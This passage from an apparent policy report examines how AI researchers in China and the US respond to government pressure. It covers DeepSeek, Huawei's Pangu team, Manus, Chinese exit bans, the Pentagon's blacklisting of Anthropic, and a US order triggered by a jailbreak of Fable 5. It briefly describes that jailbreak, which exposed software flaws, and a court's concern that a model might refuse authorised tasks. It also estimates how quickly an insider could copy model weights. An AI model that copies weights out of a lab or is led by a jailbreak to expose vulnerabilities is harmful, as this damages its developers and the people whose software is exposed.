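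DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, surprised Western observers in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public database of research publications, to trace the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They found career records for 201 of the 223 authors. Of these, 111 had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, and three of those nine still had American affiliations.

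Zegart and Johnston's study probably exaggerates the American ties of DeepSeek's researchers. Many Chinese researchers share the same name in Latin letters, so a database such as OpenAlex can merge two people into one. The study lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although press profiles describe an education and career entirely in China. It also lists a children's hospital in Boston among the researchers' current employers. If OpenAlex has mixed up some of these people, even more of DeepSeek's staff are home-grown than the study suggests.

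In Russia, programmers who had worked with people abroad were much more likely to leave. This suggests that, under pressure, DeepSeek would lose fewer people to other countries than a laboratory full of people who had returned from abroad. DeepSeek was also founded in 2023, so everyone who joined already knew about the chip ban.

The Hoover Institution updated the study in June 2026 to cover seven DeepSeek papers and 356 authors. The 2025 version found 31 people named on all five papers it covered, and the update found 31 named on all seven. If the researchers counted authors the same way both times, these should be the same 31 people, because anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five. That would be remarkable stability for a company whose rivals were offering large salaries, but authorship does not prove that someone still works there. DeepSeek marks some of its authors as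 having already left, and people may get credit for earlier work.

### Huawei's Pangu team

Huawei's Pangu language models are a better place to look for damage from export controls. The United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, well before the general chip ban, and the company trains its models mainly on its own Ascend chips. On 30 June 2025 it released Pangu Pro MoE. An anonymous group called HonestAGI then claimed the model was suspiciously similar to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

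Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the charge on 5 July. It said its engineers had used some open-source code from other models but had followed the licences and marked the copyright (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

Within a day of the denial, a long anonymous post appeared online under the title *盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu"; hw-whistleblower, 2025), written by someone claiming to be a member of the Pangu team. The post alleges that a rival group within the laboratory took models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, trained them a little further and presented them as Huawei's own. One of these models supposedly still used Qwen's names in its code and had 82 layers, while the Pangu model it was meant to be based on had 107.

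The author also describes staff from several cities gathering in Suzhou, where they lived in hotels and worked Saturdays, some for a month or two at a time. Fed-up colleagues left for ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and the video company Kuaishou. The author planned to resign too, and had asked Huawei to remove their name from some of the technical reports.

Nobody has publicly verified any of this. The author offered no internal records, for fear that Huawei's security staff would trace them, and admitted that some of the story came from colleagues. The post's many details about managers and offices suggest that its author knew the laboratory, but they don't show that the accusations are true. An employee feuding with another team would also have a motive to exaggerate. If the author is genuine, an employee leaked the story and then left, and the colleagues who left went to Chinese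 competitors.

Even by the post's account, the requirement to train on Huawei's chips is only part of the explanation. Early Ascend chips could train only in a less stable number format, and the team had few of them. Alibaba and others were training on graphics chips and pulling ahead. One large training run failed, managers lost patience and morale collapsed. The author says the copied models appeared at this point, when the honest teams had little to show.

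But the team also made mistakes that had nothing to do with chips. Its early models divided text so inefficiently that every digit and space took up a separate unit, which wasted scarce computing power. The author is angry mostly about credit. The team eventually trained a large model from scratch on Ascend chips, which the post describes as a source of great pride. But people kept leaving because, the author says, the other group took their data and code and got the rewards.

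Huawei's aim of giving the world a second choice of AI hardware seems to have kept people there for a while, and it once inspired the author. This small rally effect did not last under rules the author thought unfair, as McLauchlin and Pearlman's theory would predict. Huawei also sells Ascend chips, so it might have asked the team to train on them even without American sanctions.

Wang Yunhe, who directed the laboratory and whose group the post had accused, resigned in 2026 after nearly nine years at Huawei. Digitimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* cites a report that he founded a start-up to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Many senior people at large Chinese technology companies were doing the same. No public source shows whether he left mainly because of the controversy, the chips or the chance to run his own company.

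### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, closed its operations in China in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. A source close to the company gave The Business Times two reasons. The American investment firm Benchmark had invested in Manus, which led officials in Washington to examine the deal. Manus also depended on Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic stopped providing to Chinese users.

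The second reason doesn't fit the dates well. Claude was already unavailable in mainland China, and Anthropic extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies abroad only in September 2025, two months after Manus moved, though Manus may have expected the change. Either way, American limits on funding and software seem to have mattered more than the chip ban, because Manus built its product on other companies' models.

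Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion at the end of 2025. Chinese regulators objected that Manus had taken 40 core technical staff and their data out of the country. They investigated, reportedly barred two of the co-founders from leaving China and demanded that Meta undo the purchase, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

Whether Manus defected depends on whose side it was on. The founders moved their own company, so they did not betray an employer. But Chinese regulators treated its staff and technology as a national asset, which in their view the founders had handed to an American competitor. By this report's definitions, the move to Singapore was a departure by a whole organisation. The sale to Meta comes closer to defection, though the founders sold openly and probably saw it as ordinary business.

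The affair also split another company. MiroMind, an AI start-up backed by the Chinese entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao, had arranged visas for some Chinese researchers to work in Japan and Singapore, where it could use foreign computing power. After regulators warned the company in March 2026, Chen put up what Bloomberg called a firewall between its Chinese and international businesses, banned them from sharing code and reduced the movement of staff and data between them. A co-founder, the Tsinghua professor Dai Jifeng, left after opposing the plan to relocate staff.

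MiroMind came under pressure from both the US and China, much as Yandex did from the West and Russia. The chip ban gave the company a reason to send people abroad, but Beijing made that dangerous. Chen said he could no longer bring Chinese and foreign talent together and that companies had little choice but to pick a side.

### From advice to exit bans

China has long held the passports of senior officials and state-company executives, and it has restricted travel by nuclear scientists. The government only recently extended such controls to private AI companies, and it did so in steps.

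| Date | Measure | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Advice not to visit the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers |
| Reported May 2026 | Official approval before any trip abroad | Selected people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| 15 September 2026 | National rules that allow exit bans | Citizens who break rules on importing and exporting technology, or who commit offences abroad |
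| Reported 28 September 2026 | Official approval even for short trips | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives |

Only the national rules come from a published government document. The rest comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, and neither the ministry in charge nor the companies answered Bloomberg's questions in May. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the approval list. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, so a brilliant young engineer may be on it even if her manager is not. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) takes its account of the extension to families from Bloomberg, whose sources expect the list to grow.

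The national rules are meant for wrongdoers, but their wording is broad. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who warns that China can define the offences vaguely and adjust them as it likes. Someone who breaks the law abroad can be barred from leaving China for six months to three years, starting when she returns. A researcher in California who fears that officials might object to her work there can avoid the ban by not returning.

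### Do exit controls keep people in?

The controls probably work for people already on the list. The rule on families stops them from going on holiday together and not coming back. Shahram Amiri's return to Iran suggested that a family left behind is a strong reason to go home.

The effect could be the opposite for people not yet on the list. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying at home and going abroad earlier in their careers. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a new graduate values a job in Hangzhou 5 points more than one in California. She also sees a 40 percent chance that living abroad later will be worth 30 points to her, an average of 12. If she can leave whenever she likes, staying is worth 5 + 12 = 17 and leaving now is worth 12, so she stays.

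Now let q be the chance that officials put her on the list before she wants to go. Staying is worth

5 + 12 × (1 − q)

and this falls below 12 once q is higher than about 42 percent. She then leaves at once, although she would rather have stayed for now. Because officials pick people by importance, q is highest for the most promising graduates, who also get the best foreign offers. A Chinese researcher in the United States who is thinking of going home faces a similar calculation. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that such returns "might be one way journeys".

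No data yet show which effect is larger. The approval rule can't explain why 69 percent of Chinese-educated authors worked in China in 2025, because they submitted their papers a year before Bloomberg first reported the rule, while they were still free to leave. InfoCom reports that about 20 percent of engineering students at Tsinghua University applied to American institutions in 2026, down from 50 percent before 2020. This doesn't suggest a rush to leave early, but these applications also came before the rules of September 2026, and American visa policy had given students other reasons not to apply.

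Damien Ma told The Business Times that carrots work much better than sticks for keeping talent. His figures give this some support, since China's share rose so much before the government introduced restrictions. The government may have added them because it fears a loss that has not happened yet, or because it knows about departures that conference papers do not show, and engineers in Hangzhou have to guess which. Lukyanov's model, in which leaders signal by tightening the rules, is consistent with either explanation.

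### Chips, pay and start-ups

If a chip shortage were driving people out of Chinese AI, they would be expected to move to places with plenty of chips, and the companies with the fewest chips would be expected to lose the most people. None of the known moves fits the first prediction, and only the departures from Huawei fit the second. Huawei's engineers reportedly left a team that was short of computing power, but they joined other Chinese companies under the same American controls. Those companies probably had more Nvidia chips than Huawei, better prospects and, if the post is right, fairer managers.

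Pay is a more direct explanation for many moves, including those to China. Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* reports that a headhunter from Beijing booked a trip to Meta's home town when the company announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10 percent of its staff. Some of his clients had authorised him to match or beat Silicon Valley salaries, and the money goes further in China. Returning researchers also told Mint that being Chinese had made it harder for them to reach leadership posts in the United States.

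Yang gave up an American career for a start-up, and Wang left a laboratory with thousands of Ascend chips for one. Neither needed pressure from a foreign government to make the move. Senior staff at OpenAI, which faced no chip ban, were also leaving to found companies in the same years.

American policy has probably helped China keep people, more through how it treats individuals than through export controls. Chinese students faced visa delays and talk of an outright ban, and in a 2021 survey 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Graduates who expect such treatment have less reason to leave China, which reduces any advantage the chip ban might have given American employers in recruiting them.

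US export controls are no longer the only cause of the chip shortage. Donald Trump claimed in 2026, according to ACS, that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted them to develop their own. If that is right, an engineer who quit Alibaba over slow hardware could blame either government, and a resignation letter that mentioned chips would not show which government's policy had led her to leave.

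Export controls were clearly the reason the Americans left chip plants, and they contributed, along with American investment rules and Beijing's response, to Manus's move and MiroMind's split. These cases involve a few hundred people at most. In no public case did an insider at a Chinese AI company pass secrets to the United States or damage the work because of the chip ban. China's security services might well keep such a case quiet, and the country's exit controls suggest that they are looking for one.

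## How did staff at American AI companies respond to pressure from their own government?

In 2026 the US government twice put pressure on Anthropic, first over how the military could use its Claude models and then over who could use two of them. Most of Anthropic's staff stayed, and hundreds of people at rival companies protested against the government's demands.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on a court filing by Anthropic. Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous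 warfare, in which machines kill without human involvement.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 the department had set a deadline and made two threats. It might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models. It might also label the company a "supply chain risk", which would stop defence suppliers from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The threats seem inconsistent, since the second treats Claude as something the military must get rid of even though the first implies that the military needs it.

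Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said the Pentagon had offered concessions in the talks, and a senior defence official accused Anthropic of putting American safety at risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 26 February that the company could not comply. The talks collapsed the next day, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 4 March the Pentagon sent formal notices that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label it had previously given only to foreign companies.

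### The letter "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies signed an open letter urging their leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They checked that signatories worked where they claimed to, but let them stay anonymous in public.

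The letter's signatories accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that its rival would yield. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they argued that this could work only if "none of us know where the others stand". The letter's aim was "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in Reece, 2026), the coordinating use of public letters described earlier.

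| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, early evening in California | more than 160 | more than 40 | more than 200 |
| 27 February | almost 400 | more than 50 | more than 450 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| 10 March | no breakdown | no breakdown | nearly 900 |

The first row comes from Axios and the second from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The exact figures for 28 February come from a blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives the same numbers, but neither is a strong source. The March total comes from Nolan (2026), *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* gives an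 eventual total of almost a thousand.

The number of signatures more than tripled in two days, as Granovetter's model would predict if many people were waiting for others to sign first. But the Pentagon's deadline also fell on the second day, and more employees learned about the letter from press coverage, so the count alone can't show why they signed.

Only a small minority of employees signed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, according to Axios. By 28 February, about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's staff and at least 0.9 percent of OpenAI's had signed. Most people at Alphabet don't build AI models, so the share among those who do was probably higher. About half of the signatories on 27 February were anonymous, which suggests that many worried about how their managers or the government might react.

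The letter also didn't say what its signatories would do if their leaders ignored it. OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave during the crisis of 2023, but this time executives could disappoint them without expecting a mass exit. Even a joint refusal wouldn't have left the Pentagon without a supplier, because Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed earlier that week to provide models for classified work.

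OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to a memo seen by Axios. He also told CNBC that he didn't think the Pentagon should be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act. Hours after Anthropic's talks broke down, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected", as Nolan writes. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and accused Altman of lying in public about it. Employees could see from the letter where their colleagues stood, but it did not keep their leaders together.

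More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on its Gemini models, The Decoder reports. A coalition of unions and activist groups at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet urged executives to refuse the Pentagon. It linked the dispute to a separate complaint about the companies' work for immigration agencies, so its letter is weaker evidence of how employees felt about Anthropic in particular.

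In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the military still got its system. In February 2025 Google dropped its internal ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance.

### A court brief and a resignation

On 9 March Anthropic sued the government in two courts over the supply chain label. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They included Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior researchers. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would make the country less competitive in science and industry.

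These employees had no obvious commercial reason to help Anthropic, since their own companies could expect more military business if the Pentagon shut it out. They may have feared that a government able to blacklist one American developer for refusing a contract term could later do the same to their employers. They may also have agreed with Anthropic's two limits, which many of their colleagues had just endorsed.

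Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned in protest at the Pentagon deal after about 16 months in the role. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". At least in that statement, she objected partly to how quickly OpenAI had decided. WrittenlyHub reports that two OpenAI researchers also criticised the deal publicly, but does not report that either resigned.

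Hers is the only resignation Nolan links to the dispute, though Nolan writes that OpenAI lost "at least one" person. Others may have left without giving a reason, and a few such resignations would be hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover.

### Opposite rulings on the blacklisting

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two notices under different laws, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions about them. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March. She found from the Pentagon's records that it had acted because of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". In August she ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech.

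In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law depends on what the company does rather than its reasons. On that reading, a supplier that openly builds limits into its product can pose the same legal risk as one that secretly sabotages it.

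Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreigners to cover ordinary contractors. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, though a company suing over its losses has reason to give a high figure. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

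### The order to shut out foreigners

On 12 June, while the court cases were under way, Anthropic received a US government order about two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

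The letter came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, whose 2022 chip controls on China had limited what Americans could do in Chinese chip plants. This new order limited what foreigners could use in America. National Law Review calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

Officials acted after learning of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found they could prompt Fable 5 to reveal flaws in vulnerable software. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had told Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press reports.

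Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak worked only in one narrow case and that people could get similar results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Neither side published enough for an outsider to judge how serious the flaw was.

### How an employee can count as an export

The order could apply to people in Anthropic's own offices because of the deemed export rule. Under US law, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An employer therefore needs a licence to show controlled code to a German engineer in San Francisco if it would need one to send the code to Germany.

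Universities and manufacturers have dealt with this rule for decades in fields such as aerospace and nuclear physics. It normally exempts permanent residents (green card holders). The June order may have been stricter, since *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as covering all of Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

It is harder to restrict access to a language model than to a set of blueprints. National Law Review points out that a foreign employee or contractor could use a controlled model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated system that sends requests to it. A company would have to find every such connection as well as check who logs in. At an AI laboratory, the foreign engineers who lose access may also be the ones who know how to fix the model.

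Anthropic could presumably have identified its foreign employees from personnel records, but it had no way to sort users by nationality in real time, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. The company had less than 90 minutes to act, according to NDTV, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

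### Alarm inside Anthropic and at its rivals

Anthropic's staff were confused. Managers' explanations changed several times over the following days, according to a New York Times account that NDTV summarises. Some employees first heard that foreign companies might get access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security flaw. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one wrote in a message that the newspaper saw. Another asked, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?"

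Gizmodo, citing the same newspaper's coverage, reports that some employees had become convinced the administration was trying to harm Anthropic. That was a natural conclusion after the blacklisting in March, whatever the real reason for the order. The messages also show some frustration with the company's managers, who may not have known much more than their staff. Reporters choose the most striking messages, so a handful of quotations is poor evidence of how most employees felt.

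Executives at rival companies worried about their own foreign staff. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees on Slack that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI takes this from a report by The Information.

Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American laboratories at up to 70 percent. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the laboratories' own engineers. This doesn't follow, because many foreign-born people have become American citizens. Suppose a laboratory has 100 engineers and 70 were born abroad, including 25 who are now citizens and 20 who have green cards. An order covering every non-citizen would bar 45 engineers, while one with the usual exemption for green card holders would bar 25, which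 would still be a severe loss.

By the morning of 1 July, about 18 days after the letter, the Commerce Department had reversed its decision. OpenAI had more reason to worry than Anthropic because, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the administration had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model.

### Did foreign researchers leave?

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China. No public count or named resignation yet supports his prediction. The previous section described an increase in senior researchers returning to China, but recruiters counted those moves up to April 2026, before the order.

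Eighteen days is very little time to find a job in another country and move a family. Many foreign engineers have visas tied to their employer and usually get only 60 days to find a new one after they resign. This is the penalty for leaving in the earlier inequality, and it applies most to the people the order affected. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month, after investors valued it at $965 billion, so employees with shares had a strong financial reason to wait. An engineer who decided in June to leave eventually might not appear in any figures before 2027.

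The China Initiative better shows what longer pressure can do. The US Justice Department started it in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned failures to disclose ties to China on grant applications. The department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen, most of Chinese origin. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, lost his laboratory after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The department formally ended the programme on 23 February 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, while broadening its efforts against other hostile states.

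In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), an early version of a study published in 2023, Xie, Lin and colleagues used the institutional affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to track scientists of Chinese origin who moved from the United States to China. They compared the number returning each year with the level in 2005–2010, separately for three broad fields and for junior and experienced scholars. A scholar counted as experienced after 25 publications.

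| Returns to China, as a multiple of the 2005–2010 level | 2018 | 2021, except in life sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Junior scholars | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Experienced scholars | 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 |

Returns had therefore grown severalfold before the initiative could have had much effect. Xie and colleagues say the trend accelerated after 2018. The ranges are too wide for more than a rough estimate, but their midpoints support this mainly for experienced scholars, whose returns rose by about 24% of the baseline a year up to 2018 and about 67% of the baseline a year afterwards. For junior scholars, the increase was about 33% of the baseline a year in both periods.

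The study has no comparison group of similar scientists whom the initiative didn't target. China was offering returning scientists money and status in the same years, and the pandemic began in the middle of the period. The study also counts how many scientists returned, not what share of them did, so the number could rise simply because more Chinese scientists had moved to America. The initiative probably led some scientists to return, but it's impossible to tell from the data how many.

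Some of those who left worked on AI. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a centre for computer vision and machine learning at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he intended to return to China. He later became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Chinese social media users sarcastically thanked Trump for sending him back, but this does not prove why he left.

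Between December 2021 and March 2022 the same researchers surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. But Xie and colleagues note that the number who had returned to China was very small compared with the total. The survey relied on volunteers, and the researchers warn that it probably exaggerates the initiative's harm. Respondents who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian violence almost as often as government investigations.

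Junior faculty were more likely than senior faculty to say they had considered leaving, but returns had accelerated more among experienced scholars, who may have had better offers. If a laboratory asked its foreign engineers about their plans, the unhappy ones it identified would therefore not necessarily be the ones about to leave.

Many scientists sought to reduce their risk without leaving. Forty-five percent of those who had held federal grants said they now wished to avoid applying for them, mostly because they feared prosecution for mistakes on forms. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, investigated scientists with ties to China in the same period. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* finds that scientific output and collaboration can be very sensitive to this kind of political pressure. A foreign engineer at an AI company might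 likewise stay in her job but avoid its most sensitive models, so the company would lose some of her skill without any increase in departures.

The June order lasted about 18 days and led to no reported arrests, while the China Initiative lasted more than three years and put people at risk of prison. If the initiative drove out only a small share of those who felt threatened by it, one short order is unlikely to have made many staff leave. Repeated orders could have a larger effect, because foreign staff would start to expect more of them when deciding where to build a career.

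### Mostly protest, with a few leaks and one resignation

| What insiders did | Response |
|---|---|
| Almost a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed the open letter | Protest |
| More than 30 employees of rival companies supported Anthropic in court | Protest |
| Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI and explained why | Departure, with public protest |
| Someone showed Anthropic employees' messages to The New York Times | Leak |
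| Someone gave the press the internal messages from Altman and Kwon | Leak, unless the company approved it |

The last case is uncertain because companies sometimes let a flattering memo reach reporters. Both messages showed OpenAI's leaders standing up to the government, so the company had little reason to mind. The messages from Anthropic's staff were more awkward for Anthropic, though they also won it some sympathy.

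No public report describes defection or insider sabotage in either episode. Amazon's researchers worked for a supplier and reported a security flaw, which is not defection, as explained earlier. The government also needed defectors less than a foreign power would, because it could legally compel Anthropic to act and wanted the company to change its terms or restrict its models rather than hand over secrets.

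### Did the pressure unite Anthropic and divide its rivals?

Anthropic probably held together, although the evidence is thin. No resignation over either episode seems to have become public. The February dispute also met most of the conditions under which Stein found that threats unite a group. It affected the whole company, and the leaders gave clear reasons for refusing. Many employees had presumably joined because they liked Anthropic's caution, so if McLauchlin and Pearlman are right, the pressure should have strengthened an agreement that already existed. But no staff survey from before the dispute is public, and the coming stock market listing gave even unhappy employees a reason to stay.

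June was a harder test of staff unity because employees did not know what they were supposed to oppose. Kahn reported that Dean Ball, a policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, speculated that Anthropic's more safety-minded employees might welcome anything that slowed AI development. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, noted that Anthropic had recently called for a pause in developing the most powerful models. An employee can want a pause and still resent how the government imposed one, so Ball's guess does not imply that the company was divided.

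The February dispute divided some staff at Google and OpenAI from their leaders. Neither company split into rival organisations, and most employees signed nothing. OpenAI's leaders had more to gain than Anthropic's from agreeing to the Pentagon's terms, because they could win a contract that their competitor had just lost. The government combined the two pressures that Seymour, Bakke and Cunningham link to fragmentation when it threatened one company and offered business to another.

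The June order gave OpenAI's leaders and staff a reason to agree, because it offered the company no contract and the same rule could have shut out OpenAI's own foreign engineers. Kwon was therefore arguing for what many of his employees wanted. The foreign engineers could not avoid that risk by moving to Anthropic or Google, which operate under the same American law.

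## How does work on code and model weights change who can leave, damage or split a programme?

When the US government's order arrived in June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models for everyone. If an employee had already copied the weights, the company could not have taken that copy back. An insider can copy weights and code without removing the originals, because they are files. The data centres that produce them stay in place, and the people who understand them can leave but can't be copied.

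| Asset | Can an insider copy it? | What a breakaway group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, in hours | A complete copy, if a member has access |
| Code | Yes, usually in minutes | A complete copy, but rarely a legal right to use it |
| Training data | Yes, though it may take days | A complete copy, with similar legal risks |
| Tacit knowledge | Only by teaching someone else | Whatever its members know |
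| Chips and data centres | No | Whatever it can buy, rent or win in a settlement |

### Copying a trillion parameters

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and stores each in one byte. It takes up about one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, so a connection of 1 gigabit per second carries it in

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

Copying a terabyte of model weights over an ordinary home connection would take 37 hours at the typical upload speed of about 60 megabits per second given in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A company can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch the transfer to nine days, which gives the security team more time to notice, but it wouldn't stop an administrator who can plug in a portable drive.

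RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels", because a thief can use them without paying for the data, algorithms and computing power behind them. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough to run the model in the example for a few users. Macrocosmos AI's blog post *Orion-100B* puts the cost of eight such chips at roughly $50 an hour.

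Stolen weights lose value when the programme finishes a better model, which gives a rival another reason to prefer an insider who stays in the job. The programme may not notice the theft, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

### The machines stay behind

A group that leaves with the weights can run the old model but may lack the data centres to train the next one. At the time of Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, xAI's data centre in Memphis drew 350 megawatts and OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, drew 240. Both companies planned to expand these sites beyond a gigawatt. Newcomers can't build similar sites quickly. *The Fight Over Data Centers*, a 2026 opinion piece in Observer, counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

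A breakaway group can rent machines if the owner agrees. In 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power, so they could expect to have chips there. The former Yandex engineers at Nebius had a data centre in Finland. Dissidents in a state project would have neither option if the government owned all the machines.

Fixed machines also make a programme easier to coerce. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres are easy to detect and that only a few organisations control them. A government can cut off their supply of power or chips without knowing who the engineers are.

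### What engineers know but haven't written down

Much of the research on tacit knowledge concerns nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the bomb's history and its designers' recollections to argue that the bomb could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. If design work stopped and older designers trained no successors, a state that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it rather than copy it.

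Eugene Wigner thought designing the atomic bomb would be so easy that he advised Edward Teller not to join the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi in The Independent, the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the project's physicists had not foreseen.

AI development probably depends less on tacit knowledge than bomb-making does. A training program runs much the same way whoever starts it, and engineers can test many changes in hours. But the program may rely on one company's hardware, and the files rarely record what the team tried and rejected. Someone who remembers the failed experiments can save a new employer a lot of computing power.

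Nobody seems to have published a measure of how much know-how leaves an AI company with its staff, but the speed at which new companies catch up gives a rough idea. Three former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral AI in April 2023, and it released a competitive small model that September. The founders had experience of training such models, but they could also read Meta's published research and had raised more than €100 million, so their know-how explains only part of their speed.

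This know-how also goes out of date. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year. The policy makes sense only if what they know is much less useful a year later. Stolen weights go out of date too. A government that steals them but recruits nobody who trained them can run and adapt the model, but must work out for itself how to build a better one.

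### How many developers can a project lose?
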